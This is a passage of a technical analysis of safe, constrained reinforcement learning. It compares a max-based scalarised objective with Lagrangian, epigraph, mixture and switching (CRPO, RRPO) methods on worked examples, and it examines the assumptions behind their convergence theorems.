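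Short descriptions of the method tend to omit this middle case, where a policy exceeds a limit by too little for the cost term to take over. Ganguly and colleagues first describe the formula as focusing on violations whenever a limit is exceeded. They give the exact condition only in their appendix, where the cost term takes over once the violation is larger than J0/λ. There they contrast this with CRPO, a switching method that turns to cost as soon as a policy crosses the limit.

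Starting from any of the three policies, training with small steps moves p towards 0.1, where both terms equal 0.05. The graph of the larger term has a kink there, with a slope of −0.5 on one side and about 0.26 on the other, so it has no ordinary gradient at that point. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, handle such kinks with subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with corners. Near the kink, updates alternate between reducing cost and regaining reward, so p stays close to 0.1.

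### What the scaling factor does

The SO solution for a given λ is the value of p at which the two terms are equal. To find it, we solve 9.5p/(λ(0.1 + 0.9p)) = 0.1 − 0.5p, which reduces to a quadratic equation in p.

| λ | Exit probability p | Reward R | Peak value | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 72.4 | 0.495 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 40.0 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.187 | 27.1 | 0.407 | 0.0066 |
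| 10,000 | 0.199 | 25.8 | 0.401 | 0.0007 |
| Best feasible policy | 0.200 | 25.7 | 0.400 | 0 |

All four SO solutions exceed the limit by exactly J0/λ. The same thing happens in other problems where reward and limit conflict. As long as the objective term is larger than the cost term, any change that lowers J0 improves the score, even if it raises cost. Such changes keep improving the score after the policy has crossed the limit, until the two terms are equal at Jc − b = J0/λ. However, if the policy with the lowest J0 exceeds the limit by less than its own J0/λ, the cost term never becomes as large as the objective term, and SO returns that policy.

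This excess occurs even when every value is known perfectly, because the exact minimiser of the SO formula is over the limit, whereas CPO's overshoots come from estimation errors. The excess is at least predictable, since it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ and, for a given λ, is larger in tasks where even good policies have a high J0. Errors in estimating J0 and Jc add to it.

A suitable λ depends on the scale of the problem. Ganguly and colleagues used λ = 50 for their main algorithm in all their small test environments. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, J0/λ is at most 2. An excess of 2 would be modest in their river-swimming task, where the limit is about 42. But in the two-action problem, λ = 50 gives a peak value of 0.47, and an agent that ignored the limit altogether would reach only 0.5.

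The river-swimming task also shows the effect of λ in training. A swimmer moves left or right among six islands, and both the highest reward and the highest cost are at the right-hand end. When Ganguly and colleagues raised λ, the reward and the cumulative cost both fell. They explain that if λ is too small, the objective term dominates even when the policy exceeds the cost limit.

The formula allows a very large λ, but this can slow learning. At λ = 1,000, the slope of the cost term near the solution is 0.5 and that of the objective term is about 0.013. If one update overshoots towards safety, plain gradient descent with a fixed step size needs about 38 updates to recover, compared with two at λ = 100. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid this slowdown by leaving λ out of the policy updates, which use the unscaled reward or cost advantages.

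### Aiming below the limit

Since the excess is predictable, a designer can compensate by aiming lower. Ganguly and colleagues add a margin ξ to the cost term:

min over π of max{ J0(π)/λ, Jc(π) − b + ξ }.

This is the original formula with a limit of b − ξ instead of b. With λ = 1,000 and a margin ξ of 0.01, the limit in the two-action problem becomes 0.39. The SO solution is p ≈ 0.206, with a peak value of about 0.397 and a reward of 25.1. The peak value exceeds the tightened limit by 0.007 but meets the real one, and the reward is only 0.6 below the best feasible reward. Ganguly and colleagues need the margin to prove that their policy is feasible, but they left it out of their experiments.

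The margin has to suit λ. With λ = 100, a margin of 0.01 is too small, and the peak value is still 0.443. With λ = 1,000, a margin of 0.1 is too large. It raises p to 0.384 and cuts the reward to 14.5, although the limit allows 25.7.

The ideal margin ξ is J0*/λ, where J0* is the objective of the best feasible policy. With this margin, the best feasible policy scores exactly J0*/λ, because its cost term is at most ξ. A policy could score lower only if it had J0 < J0* and Jc < b, but no such policy exists, because it would be feasible and have a lower objective than the best feasible policy. In the two-action problem J0* is 6.79, so the ideal margin is 0.068 for λ = 100 and 0.0068 for λ = 1,000. Both pairs of λ and ξ give p = 0.2 exactly.

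Designers seldom know J0* in advance. The method that preceded SO searches for it. The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues writes the constrained problem in what optimisation theory calls epigraph form:

minimise y, subject to min over π of max{ J0(π) − y, Jc(π) − b } ≤ 0.

The number y is a guess at J0*. For each guess, the algorithm trains a policy to minimise the expression with the max. If the result is zero or less, some policy meets the limit with an objective of y or better, so the next guess can be lower; if it is positive, the guess was too low. In the two-action problem, y = 8 succeeds because any p from 0.2 to about 0.35 gives a result of zero or less, while y = 5 fails because the smallest achievable value is about 0.05. The next guess is the midpoint, 6.5, which also fails, and repeatedly halving the interval converges to 6.79.

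Each guess requires its own round of training. Ganguly and colleagues ran this algorithm for comparison with ten guesses and 100 policy updates per guess. They object that the search depends on accurate estimates, because noise can make a failed guess look like a success, and the search then discards the half of the range that contains the answer.

SO trains only once. Its relation to the epigraph form becomes clear from rewriting the formula with the margin:

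max{ J0/λ, Jc − b + ξ } = ξ + max{ (J0 − λξ)/λ, Jc − b }.

The product λξ replaces the guess y. Without a margin, SO is equivalent to guessing that a feasible policy can achieve J0 = 0. This is too optimistic whenever reward and limit conflict, so the solution exceeds the limit. With λ = 1,000 and a margin of ξ = 0.01, the guess is 10, which is worse than the true value of 6.79, and the solution stays within the limit. SO still requires knowing J0*, but a large λ reduces the effect of a poor guess by turning an error in J0 into a small error in cost.

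An erratum to the epigraph paper withdraws the proof that gradient steps solve the inner problem when the environment is uncertain, because training can stop at a local minimum. SO minimises an expression of the same form, so its training may also fail to reach the solutions the formula defines. The two-action problem has a single minimum for each λ, so this difficulty does not arise there.

### Why the objective must not be negative

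Negating the reward, the usual way to turn it into something to minimise, can make the agent far too cautious in SO. With −R as the objective and λ = 100, the solution of the two-action problem moves to p ≈ 0.447. The peak value is only 0.276, and the reward drops to about 12.4, less than half of what the limit allows.

At the best feasible policy, p = 0.2, the objective term is −25.7/100 = −0.257 and the cost term is 0. Because the cost term is larger, training keeps reducing cost at the expense of reward, even though the policy already meets the limit. It stops when both terms are about −0.124. Raising λ helps by bringing the objective term closer to zero. With λ = 1,000, the reward recovers to 22.0, but with λ = 10, the agent exits at once and earns 4, the lowest reward any policy can get.

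The minus sign has the same effect as a badly chosen margin. Since R = 80 − 8·J0, the term −R/100 equals (J0 − 10)/12.5. By the identity above, this is SO with λ = 12.5 and a margin of 0.8. That margin tightens the limit from 0.4 to −0.4, a peak value that no policy can reach.

Ganguly and colleagues state the requirement J0 ≥ 0 explicitly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define their objective as the discounted negative reward, and their proof relies on the objective term being larger than the cost term for a feasible policy. Positive rewards therefore need shifting before the proof applies. In CartPole, for example, the standard reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the pole up indefinitely has a raw objective of −100, or −4 after division by 25, the λ they used for that task. The cost term cannot fall below −2, because the limit is 2 and the peak cost cannot be negative. Without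 the shift, the cost term would always be larger for such a policy, and reward would have no influence on it. Using 1 − r as the objective instead gives 0 for each step with the pole up and 1 for each step after it has fallen.

The shift must also apply to the steps after a run ends. Suppose the designer of the two-action problem subtracts rewards from 16 instead of 8 to be safe, so that staying has an objective cost of 1 and exiting has one of 1.5. If the steps after the exit count as 0, an agent that stays forever accumulates a total objective cost of 10, while one that exits immediately accumulates only 1.5. Exiting then appears better on both reward and cost, so SO chooses p = 1 for every λ. Assigning an objective cost of 2 to each step after the exit restores the correct order.

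Even with that correction, the larger shift does harm because it adds 10 to J0 for every policy. In the original constrained problem, adding the same constant to every policy's objective would not change which feasible policy is best. In SO with λ = 100, however, the agent that never exits now has an objective term of 0.1, equal to its cost term, and any increase in p makes the score worse. SO therefore chooses p = 0, as if there were no limit. The objective should be non-negative, and close to zero for good policies.

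### Several limits and uncertain environments

With several costs J1 to JK, each with its own limit, Ganguly and colleagues put all the cost terms inside the same maximum:

min over π of max{ J0(π)/λ, J1(π) − b1, …, JK(π) − bK }.

Of the costs, only the one with the largest excess can affect an update, so the units matter. Suppose a delivery robot averages 5.5 collisions against a limit of 5, and uses 63 units of energy against a limit of 60. The excess is 0.5 for collisions and 3 for energy, so training reduces energy use first, although the robot exceeds the collision limit by 10 per cent and the energy limit by only 5 per cent. Dividing each cost by its limit would reverse the order. The formula has only one λ, so a designer who cares more about one limit than another has to rescale the costs or choose separate margins.

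Satheesh and colleagues use the same formula, with a margin, for tasks that run indefinitely and where the average cost per step matters instead of the discounted total. If each step's cost is at most 1, the average cost is also at most 1. The objective term is then at most 1/λ, and the horizon factor no longer affects the choice of λ.

In the robust form, each term takes its value from the environment in the uncertainty set that is worst for it:

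min over π of max{ max over P of J0(π,P)/λ, max over P of Jc(π,P) − b }.

A faulty door turns the two-action problem into a robust one. Suppose that when the agent tries to exit, the door jams with some probability between 0 and 0.1, and the agent collects its reward of 4 but remains inside. Jamming lets the agent earn more, so the worst case for the objective is a door that always works. The worst case for cost is a jamming probability of 0.1, where the peak value rises to 0.5(1−p)/(1−0.09p). The policy with p = 0.2 now has a worst-case peak value of 0.407, and a feasible policy needs p ≥ 0.216. SO with λ = 1,000 and no margin gives a policy with p ≈ 0.201, whose worst-case peak value exceeds the limit by 0.0068.

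The formula can handle different worst-case environments for reward and cost because it follows the slope of only one term at a time. A method that adds reward and cost together follows the sum of two slopes, each from a different environment. Kitamura and colleagues found that these slopes can cancel out at a policy that is far from the best.

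## Why not use a Lagrange multiplier?

SO takes the larger of two terms. The more common approach adds reward and cost together, after putting a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier ν, and the sum is the Lagrangian:

L(π, ν) = R(π) − ν (Jc(π) − b), with ν ≥ 0,

where R is the expected discounted reward. A primal-dual method adjusts the policy and the price in turn. It improves the policy at the current price, then raises ν if the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under. In Safety Gym, methods of this kind kept much closer to the cost limit than CPO did, so a new method needs a reason to abandon them.

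Ganguly et al. and Mukhopadhyay et al. give the duality gap as their reason. Each value of the multiplier has a highest L that any policy can achieve, and the lowest of these maxima is the dual value. The dual value is never below the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has Jc ≤ b and its L is therefore at least its reward. The duality gap is the amount by which the dual value exceeds the best feasible reward. If the gap is positive, the multiplier is tuned towards a value that no feasible policy attains.

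### Why prices work for cumulative cost

In an ordinary CMDP the gap is zero, and the proof rests on the occupancy measure. This is a table with one entry for each state and action:

x(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Each entry of x is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. R is the sum of the entries multiplied by their rewards, and Jc is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, so both are linear in x. The tables that policies can produce also obey linear equations, since the agent can only leave a state as often as it starts there or arrives. As a result, the average of two policies' tables is also the table of some policy. The CMDP becomes a linear program, and Lagrange multipliers are known to work for linear programs. Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that the duality gap is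 zero under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit.

The two-action problem from the previous section has no duality gap if its limit applies to cumulative cost. Staying forever earns 80 and costs 5 in total, while exiting at once earns 4 and costs nothing. Suppose the limit is 2. The best feasible policy exits with probability 0.13 at each step and earns 34.4. With a multiplier of 15.2, staying forever scores 80 − 15.2 × 3 = 34.4, and exiting at once scores 4 + 15.2 × 2 = 34.4. The dual value therefore equals the best feasible reward.

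But at that value of the multiplier, every policy scores 34.4, including those that break the limit. If the multiplier is slightly lower, the agent stays forever, and if it is slightly higher, the agent exits at once. Training can therefore swing between the two extremes. If the agent spends 40 per cent of training on "stay forever" and 60 per cent on "exit at once", averaging the two occupancy tables gives exactly the best policy. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives an exit probability of 0.6 and a reward of only 8.75.

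Kitamura and colleagues saw the same difference in randomly generated CMDPs with five constraints. Averaging the occupancies of a Lagrangian method's policies produced a near-optimal policy, but averaging the policies themselves did not. They add that storing past policies for averaging can be impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where each policy is a large network.

### When reward and cost have different worst environments

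The linear argument fails when the limit is robust. R is now measured in the environment that is worst for reward, and Jc in the one that is worst for cost, so the Lagrangian adds numbers from two environments with different occupancy tables. The worst environment may also change with the policy. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the set of possible tables is no longer convex, which means an average of two tables may not belong to any policy.

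This removes the usual proof but does not by itself show that a gap exists. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to construct one in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. Their problem has two states, which we can call home and away. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at home. It also receives a second reward of 1 for each step away, and the discounted total of this second reward must be at least ρ. At home, one action keeps the agent there, and the other takes it away with a probability that can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. From away, the agent always returns home at the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

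The two rewards have opposite worst cases. For the home reward, the worst environment is the one where leaving succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and for the away reward it is the one where leaving succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If the agent tries to leave with probability q, the worst-case totals are

home: 1/(0.5 + 0.1875q), away: 0.125q/(0.5 + 0.0625q).

Ma and colleagues set ρ = 1 and report a gap of 21/22. These numbers cannot be right, because no policy meets the requirement. Even an agent that always tries to leave collects only 2/9 of the away reward in the worst case. The reported gap also has the wrong sign, since it puts the dual value below the constrained optimum.

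The example does work with a lower requirement. With ρ = 0.1, the agent must try to leave with probability at least 0.42, and the best feasible policy earns 1.727. The paper's formula for the dual value gives 1.755. The theorem therefore still holds, but the gap in the repaired example is 0.027, less than 2 per cent of the reward. The example does not show how large gaps are in realistic tasks.

A Lagrange multiplier can also fail for a second reason, unrelated to the duality gap. Even with the right multiplier ν, we have to find the policy with the best Lagrangian. In an ordinary CMDP, this is a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward r − νc, which policy gradient methods can solve. But Kitamura and colleagues constructed a robust problem with only two environments in which these methods get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

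In their example, action a₁ is better for the objective, a₂ is better for the constrained cost, and the agent currently always takes a₂. Shifting some probability to a₁ improves the objective in the first environment and worsens the cost in the second by the same amount. The two slopes cancel and training stops, although a policy that takes a₁ everywhere has a better Lagrangian. A slight change to the problem turns the stopping point into a true local minimum, which pulls nearby policies towards it. The loss can be as large as 3γH/16. With γ = 0.99 that is about 18.6, on a scale where the largest possible discounted cost is 100. For a suitable limit b, training gets stuck at the value of ν that solves the dual problem, so better tuning of ν would not help.

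### The gap for peak cost

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that a peak-cost limit creates a duality gap even without uncertainty about the environment. Their evidence is the two-action problem with its original limit of 0.4 on the average peak. The best feasible policy exits with probability p = 0.2 and earns 25.7. With a price on the peak, the Lagrangian is

L(p, ν) = (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) − ν(0.1 − 0.5p).

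For any fixed ν, L is convex in p, so its maximum is at an endpoint. Never exiting gives L = 80 − 0.1ν, and exiting at once gives L = 4 + 0.4ν. The larger of these is minimised at ν = 152, where both equal 64.8. The dual value is therefore 64.8, and the duality gap is 39.1.

The shape of L also makes training unstable. At ν ≈ 194, L has zero slope at p = 0.2, so a primal-dual method could in principle stop there. But p = 0.2, the best feasible policy, then has the lowest score, 25.7, compared with 60.6 for never exiting and 81.6 for exiting at once. Any small disturbance therefore pushes the policy towards one of these extremes.

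Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that primal-dual methods are not guaranteed to find the constrained optimum for peak cost. Two calculations that are not in their paper suggest a narrower conclusion.

First, suppose the agent tosses a biased coin before the run, then stays forever with probability 0.8 or exits at once with probability 0.2. Its average reward is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, and its average peak cost is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This agent meets the limit and earns exactly the dual value. Measured by peak cost, it is no more dangerous than the policy with p = 0.2, because both reach a cost of 0.5 in four runs out of five.

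The coin toss yields more reward because a second cost of 0.5 does not raise a peak that is already 0.5. After the agent has stayed once, leaving does not make it any safer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider only policies that use the same exit probability at every step, and such policies cannot take advantage of this. An agent that remembers whether it has already stayed does not need the coin. It can exit with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise stay forever.

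The occupancy table does not show this difference. A policy that exits with probability 0.024 at every step has the same table as the coin toss and also earns 64.8, but its average peak is 0.488, which is over the limit. Unlike the average peak, cumulative cost is always the same for two policies with the same table.

The second calculation keeps the policies as they are and rewrites the limit. For a fixed exit probability, an average peak of at most 0.4 means p ≥ 0.2, so at least one action in five must be an exit. In terms of occupancies this is

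x(stay) ≤ 4 · x(exit),

which is linear. Now put a price μ on the difference x(stay) − 4x(exit). Never exiting gives x(stay) = 10 and a score of 80 − 10μ. Exiting at once gives x(exit) = 1 and a score of 4 + 4μ. The two are equal at μ = 5.43, where the score is 25.7. The gap has disappeared, although the limit allows exactly the same values of p as before.

The gap of 39.1 depends on which policies are allowed and how the constraint is written. Allowing more policies closes it by raising the best feasible reward to the dual value, while rewriting the limit closes it by lowering the dual value to the best feasible reward. The gap shows that penalising the average peak with a single multiplier cannot produce the best policy with a fixed exit probability, but not that multipliers are unsuitable for peak limits in general.

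Larger problems may not allow such a simple rewriting. But for runs of fixed length, a designer can include the largest cost so far in the state. The peak cost is then the sum of all the increases in that number, which makes it an ordinary cumulative cost, so the zero-gap result applies again. The drawback is a larger state space to learn. If the environment is uncertain, this trick would not solve the problem that reward and cost can have different worst cases.

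### Restoring duality by mixing policies

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, apply the coin toss to robust problems. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from a list and follows it to the end. They define a mixture's robust value as the average of its members' worst-case values. This makes reward and cost linear in the mixing weights, so the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. In the home-and-away problem with ρ = 0.1, the agent would follow the policy of always trying to leave in 45 per cent of episodes and the policy of never trying in the rest. It would meet the requirement and earn 1.755, which again equals the dual value.

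Their algorithm treats training as a game between two players. One finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and the other updates the multiplier with an online learning rule. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies found during training. Finding the best policy for a given multiplier is difficult when reward and cost have different worst environments. Reinforcement learning usually solves such problems with a recursion that picks the best action in each state from the estimated values of the next states, but Zhang and colleagues proved that in general no such recursion exists for the combined problem.

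The method has an efficient solution for one class of uncertainty, called R-contamination, in which the environment follows the simulator most of the time but, with a fixed probability, sends the agent to an arbitrary state. In this case the method works with a shortened horizon. It was tested on a car-racing task.

Ma and colleagues object that mixing policies changes the problem, because in the classical definition the agent randomises over actions at each step, not over whole policies at the start. Ganguly and colleagues note that the set of policies to mix grows during training, and that the method has no bound on the number of iterations it needs.

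A more practical concern is that a mixture can meet a safety limit on average while including policies that would break it if used alone. This may be acceptable for a delivery fleet that makes thousands of trips a day, but it is harder to defend for a single machine that draws the dangerous policy on its only run. A CMDP already allows some bad runs, since it limits only the average, but with a mixture the designer knows in advance which policy will produce them.

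### Searching for the best objective value

EPIRC-PGS, the epigraph method of Kitamura and colleagues, searches for the best achievable objective by repeated guesses and needs no Lagrange multipliers. Like SO, it follows one gradient at a time, so gradients from different environments cannot cancel as they do in the Lagrangian.

The search is efficient. If the largest possible objective is H = 100, ten guesses narrow the range to about 0.1. The final error is at most this remainder plus twice the sum of the errors from estimating the worst-case values and from training at each guess. The training error is the weak point because the erratum withdraws the proof that gradient steps can make it small. The bisection result still holds, but only if the inner problem can be solved another way.

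Kitamura and colleagues compared EPIRC-PGS with a Lagrangian method on two kinds of robust problem, one with five randomly generated environments and the other with a KL-divergence set around a single environment. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. EPIRC-PGS quickly found feasible policies with a low objective in both. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the KL problem, and averaging its policies failed in the five-environment problem. The erratum does not affect these results, but the problems were small enough to represent policies as tables instead of neural networks.

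The local minima acknowledged in the erratum reflect the difficulty of the problem as well as a flaw in the algorithm. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that even deciding whether an RCMDP has a feasible policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Unless P = NP, no replacement for the multiplier, including SO, can be both fast and reliable on every robust problem.

### Switching between reward and cost

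CRPO, introduced by Xu, Liang and Lan in 2021, enforces cost limits without having to set or guess a Lagrange multiplier. If the current policy breaks a limit, the next update reduces the corresponding cost. Otherwise, the update increases reward. In the two-action problem, CRPO raises p when it is below 0.2 and lowers it when it is above, so the policy hovers around the best feasible one.

Ma and colleagues identify this hovering as a weakness. Near the limit, CRPO alternates between the two kinds of update and keeps no record of the best feasible policy it has found. Its output is a random choice among its past policies. They propose a robust version called Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which uses worst-case values and remembers the best objective so far. At each iteration, RRPO does one of three things:

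- If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance δ, it improves that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the objective is more than δ below the record, it improves the objective.
- If neither is the case, it saves the policy and updates the record.

The published pseudocode does not change the policy in the last case. An implementation that followed it exactly would stop making progress at the first policy it saves, so a working implementation presumably keeps improving the objective.

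The guarantee for RRPO has a history of its own. The first version of the paper stated that the policy approaches the best feasible one as training continues. After a public review discussion, Ma and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and added an error term that no amount of training removes:

4ℓc/(1−γ)².

Here c is the largest distance between the transition probabilities of any two environments in the uncertainty set, and ℓ measures how strongly such differences affect the agent's visits to states. The tolerance δ must also exceed this term, so the term limits safety as well as reward. If ℓ is 1 and γ is 0.99, a set with c = 0.001 gives a term of 40, while the largest possible discounted total is 100. Like the CPO bound, the formula is of little use for long horizons.

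Their experiments provide more evidence about robustness than about multipliers. In a 4 × 6 grid world, the agent had to reach a target while keeping its discounted number of collisions below 0.2. It trained on a floor where it never slipped, but in the test each move could slip with probability 0.2. CRPO learned the shortest path, which is risky on a slippery floor, while RRPO learned a longer and safer one.

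In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The cost was the discounted number of steps at a speed above 0.06, with a limit of 4. Under normal gravity, both methods reached the goal and met the limit. When Ma and colleagues increased gravity by 20 per cent, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO. They picked the size of the uncertainty set by hand from five values, because larger sets made the policy too cautious and smaller ones made it behave like a non-robust policy. In both tasks, CRPO trained without protection against changes in the environment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RRPO's record-keeping.

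Only one test compares RRPO with a robust method that uses a multiplier. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on energy use, RRPO earned more reward within the limit than the robust primal-dual method. A robust method without a constraint produced the fastest runner but used too much energy. In a separate comparison with a robust version of CRPO on the same task, the reward of RRPO's final policy varied much less. Each result comes from three training runs, which is weak evidence for a general advantage over multipliers.

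The methods give quite different answers to the two-action problem, even when every value is exact.

| Method | Policy | Reward | Average peak (limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, ν = 152 | Never exit or exit at once (tied) | 80 or 4 | 0.5 or 0 |
| Mixture of policies | Never exit in 80% of runs, exit at once in 20% | 64.8 | 0.4 |
| Epigraph search | p = 0.2 | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| CRPO | p close to 0.2 | about 25.7 | about 0.4 |
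| SO, λ = 1,000 | p = 0.187 | 27.1 | 0.407 |

SO is closest to CRPO, since both improve either reward or cost at each update, never a sum of the two. Ganguly and colleagues explain that SO differs by allowing a violation of up to J0/λ before it switches to reducing cost. As λ grows, this threshold shrinks towards zero and SO behaves more like CRPO.

The switching threshold in SO depends on the policy's own objective, whereas a fixed tolerance would treat all policies alike. With λ = 100, a policy with J0 = 2 can exceed the limit by 0.02 before training switches to reducing cost, and one with J0 = 20 can exceed it by 0.2. The worst-performing policies therefore get the most leeway, which is odd for a safety rule.

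In return, SO has a single score that ranks all policies, feasible or not. Training can keep the policy with the lowest score, and the score's distance from its minimum can be used in a proof to track progress. CRPO has no such score, and an update that reduces cost may undo earlier progress on reward. Ganguly and colleagues argue that the robust version of CRPO may therefore have no guarantee of succeeding in a finite number of iterations, even with finitely many states.

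## What is guaranteed, and what do the guarantees assume?

SO gives every policy a single score, max{J0/λ, Jc − b}, so its basic guarantee has a short proof. Let π* be the best feasible policy and π̂ the policy with the lowest score.

- π* meets the limit, so its cost term is zero or less. Its objective term is never negative, so its score is J0(π*)/λ.
- π̂ has the lowest score of all, so neither of its terms can exceed J0(π*)/λ.

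Applied to the objective term, this gives J0(π̂) ≤ J0(π*). Applied to the cost term, it gives

Jc(π̂) − b ≤ J0(π*)/λ ≤ H/λ,

where the last inequality assumes an objective cost of at most 1 per step. The SO solution is therefore at least as good as the constrained optimum on the objective, and exceeds the limit by at most H/λ. Ganguly and colleagues set λ = 2H/ε and conclude that the violation is at most ε. The proof above gives ε/2 for the same λ, but they need the other half later, to absorb training errors.

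In the two-action problem, H is 10 and J0(π*) is 6.79, so we can compare the bounds with the exact solutions.

| λ | Actual excess | J0(π*)/λ | H/λ | Stated bound, 2H/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.679 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For large λ, J0(π*)/λ is almost exact. At λ = 10 all three bounds are useless, since even an agent that never exits exceeds the limit by only 0.1.

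The proof doesn't depend on what Jc measures, so it covers cumulative cost, peak cost and worst-case values. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapt it to peak cost, but the first version of their paper reverses an inequality. In that version, the minimiser's score is at least J0(π*)/λ, when it should be at most that, and the violation bound doesn't follow from the reversed form. A revision corrects the inequality. The first version also bounds J0(π*), a discounted total, by the largest single-step cost, although a total can be H times larger.

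According to the paper's abstract, the SO solution attains the same reward as the original problem. In the two-action problem with λ = 100, however, the SO solution earns 40.0 while the best feasible policy earns 25.7, because the SO solution breaks the limit.

### From the exact solution to a trained policy

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum. Suppose it stops at a policy π whose score is Δ above the lowest possible. The same argument then gives

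J0(π) ≤ J0(π*) + λΔ and Jc(π) − b ≤ J0(π*)/λ + Δ.

A large λ reduces the excess built into the formula but magnifies the effect of training error on the objective. To get within ε of the best objective, training has to bring the score within ε/λ of its minimum. With λ = 1,000, keeping the objective error within 1 requires keeping the score error within 0.001.

Ganguly and colleagues analyse an algorithm called Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), which improves the larger term at each update and returns the policy with the lowest score it has found. Their main result, Theorem 4.1, uses the version of SO with a margin ξ and sets λ = 2H/min{ξ, 1}. Under the assumptions discussed below, RNPG returns a policy that meets the limit and is within ε of the best objective after a number of updates of order

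S log|A| / (ε² ξ² (1−γ)² (1−β)²).

S is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The number β, between 0 and 1, depends on the uncertainty set.

The margin ξ reduces a small violation to none. Theorem 4.1 assumes that π* stays below the limit by at least ξ, so its score with the margin included is J0(π*)/λ, which is at most ξ/2. Training adds at most another ξ/2. The returned policy therefore has Jc − b + ξ ≤ ξ, which means Jc ≤ b.

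Without a known margin, Theorem 6.1 sets ξ = 0 and λ = 2H/ε. The policy is again within ε of the best objective, but it may exceed the limit by up to ε. Half of that allowance covers the excess in the formula and the rest covers training error. The number of updates is now of order

log|A| / (ε⁴ (1−γ)⁴ (1−β)²).

Halving ε multiplies the number of required updates by 16, compared with 4 in Theorem 4.1, because λ now grows as ε shrinks, so the score has to be accurate to order ε².

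The powers of 1/(1−γ) in the paper are inconsistent. Theorem 4.1 has the second power. The lemma behind it has the fourth power and a separate factor λ², which contributes two more. The derivation in the appendix supports neither count. It bounds the score error after T updates by roughly

H √S log|A| / ((1−β)√T),

and setting this equal to ε/λ gives the fourth power in both theorems. It also gives a factor S that the statement of Theorem 6.1 omits. At γ = 0.99, going from the second power to the fourth multiplies the number of updates by 10,000. The dependence on ε is unaffected.

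### A best policy strictly inside the limit

Theorem 4.1 requires the best feasible policy to stay below the limit by at least a positive margin ξ. This is much stronger than Slater's condition, which only requires some policy, possibly a very bad one, to stay strictly below the limit. When reward and limit conflict, the best policy usually sits on the limit. In the two-action problem, the best policy's peak value is exactly 0.4, which is the limit, so ξ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

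In an ordinary CMDP, the assumption can hold only if the limit does not change the best achievable objective. Suppose the best feasible policy were strictly inside the limit and some infeasible policy had a better objective. Mixing a little of the infeasible policy's occupancy table into the feasible policy's would improve the objective without reaching the limit, so the feasible policy would not be the best. Occupancy tables do not mix this way in robust problems, so exceptions may exist there. Satheesh and colleagues make the same assumption for tasks with an average cost per step.

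A weaker guarantee still holds if we compare the result with the best policy under the tightened limit b − ξ. The same proof applies and assumes only that some policy meets the tightened limit. For the two-action problem with ξ = 0.01, Theorem 4.1 gives λ = 2,000, and the exact solution is p ≈ 0.213, with a peak value of 0.393 and a reward of 24.5. This solution meets the real limit. Its reward is higher than the 23.9 earned by the best policy under the tightened limit, but lower than the 25.7 possible under the real limit.

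Ganguly and colleagues point out that a designer needs to know or estimate only ξ, not the best policy. But estimating how far an unknown policy lies below the limit is not easy.

### Perturbed environments close to the simulator

Both theorems restrict the uncertainty set. For every transition, and every environment in the set,

γ · p(s′|s,a) ≤ β · p₀(s′|s,a), with β < 1,

where p₀ is the probability in the simulator and p the probability in the perturbed environment. Ganguly and colleagues explain the condition as a matter of support: anything that can happen in the perturbed environment must also be possible in the simulator, since otherwise training would never sample it.

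The inequality is far stricter than that. It keeps the ratio p/p₀ below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99, so no transition may become more than about 1 per cent more likely than in the simulator. In the river-swimming task, a swimmer heading right from a middle island advances with probability 0.3, and the inequality would let this rise only to 0.303.

The faulty door in the two-action problem also violates the condition. If the door always works in the simulator, any chance of jamming in the worst environment violates it. If the door jams 5 per cent of the time in the simulator, then at γ = 0.9 the jamming probability in the worst environment can be at most about 5.6 per cent, but in the example it was 10 per cent.

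The proof uses the condition to replace the worst environment's transitions with the simulator's. Each future step then multiplies the remaining difference between two policies by β, and summing these differences gives the factor 1/(1−β). Since the simulator belongs to its own uncertainty set, β cannot be smaller than γ. The factor (1−β)⁻² is therefore at least H², although the formulas do not show this dependence on the horizon explicitly. Widening the set increases this factor further. At γ = 0.99, allowing transitions to become 0.5 per cent more likely raises it from 10,000 to about 39,000.

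Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the condition in their experiments, and they suggest, based on their good results, that it may matter less in practice than in theory. That is plausible, since the condition is part of the proof and the algorithm never uses β, but it means the theorems don't cover the experiments. Satheesh and colleagues note that the condition fails at γ = 1, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1 and so p cannot be smaller than p₀ for every next state. For their average-cost setting, they instead assume a direct bound on how much worse the performance gap can be in the worst environment.

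### One policy for every starting state

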